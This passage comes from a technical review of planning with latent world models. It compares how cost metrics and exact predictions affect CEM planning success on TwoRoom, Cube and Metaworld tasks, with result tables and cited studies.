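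With the released weights, success at 75 steps rose from 28 to 95 percent. The predictions from these weights are therefore good enough for a nonlinear metric to work, so the 34 percent in Singh's test must be partly due to the score used there. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the goals here are nearer than Singh's.

The perfect-predictor test gives a full table of single and joint replacements, from 100 episodes per task. The figures are success rates in percent.

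| Task | Original agent | Exact predictions | New metric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 steps ahead | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube, 100 steps ahead | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |

On TwoRoom, almost all of the gain comes from the metric. Exact predictions slightly lowered the original agent's performance, and Gao and colleagues found a similar drop. The paper examined 11 episodes with nearer goals that the agent solved with learned predictions but failed with exact ones. In all 11 failures, the dot stopped beside the door, where moving towards the goal raises the true latent cost before lowering it. Errors in the learned predictions may have made the estimated cost of the right move lower than its true cost.

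Gao and colleagues blamed the search for their TwoRoom failures, but they kept latent distance as the metric throughout, so their result is compatible with Singh's. Li and colleagues found that the metric affects which candidates CEM finds. The 300 candidates gave up to 128 pixels of progress when their time-based score guided the search, compared with 38 when latent distance guided it.

A better search can still help after the metric has improved. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) tested LeWorldModel at the same two goal distances. With latent distance as the metric, it reached 84 percent of the near goals and 13 percent of the far ones. A learned estimate of the remaining steps raised these to 100 and 73 percent with CEM. When a trained network that improves plans step by step used the same estimate, it reached 99 percent of the far goals. With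 PLDM, the learned estimate did not help CEM on far goals (49 percent, compared with 52 percent for latent distance), but the trained network reached 94 percent.

Singh tested only TwoRoom, and other tasks can fail for other reasons. In the Cube results above, exact predictions added 24 points once the metric had changed, so repairing only the metric would have left a large part of the problem unsolved. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) found that, in every navigation task tested, latent distance stops indicating which way to move when the agent is away from the goal. On nine Metaworld tasks, however, the distance gave far more weight to the robot arm than to the object, so it rewarded matching the arm's pose more than finishing the task. A metric that only extends the range of latent distance would not correct that weighting.
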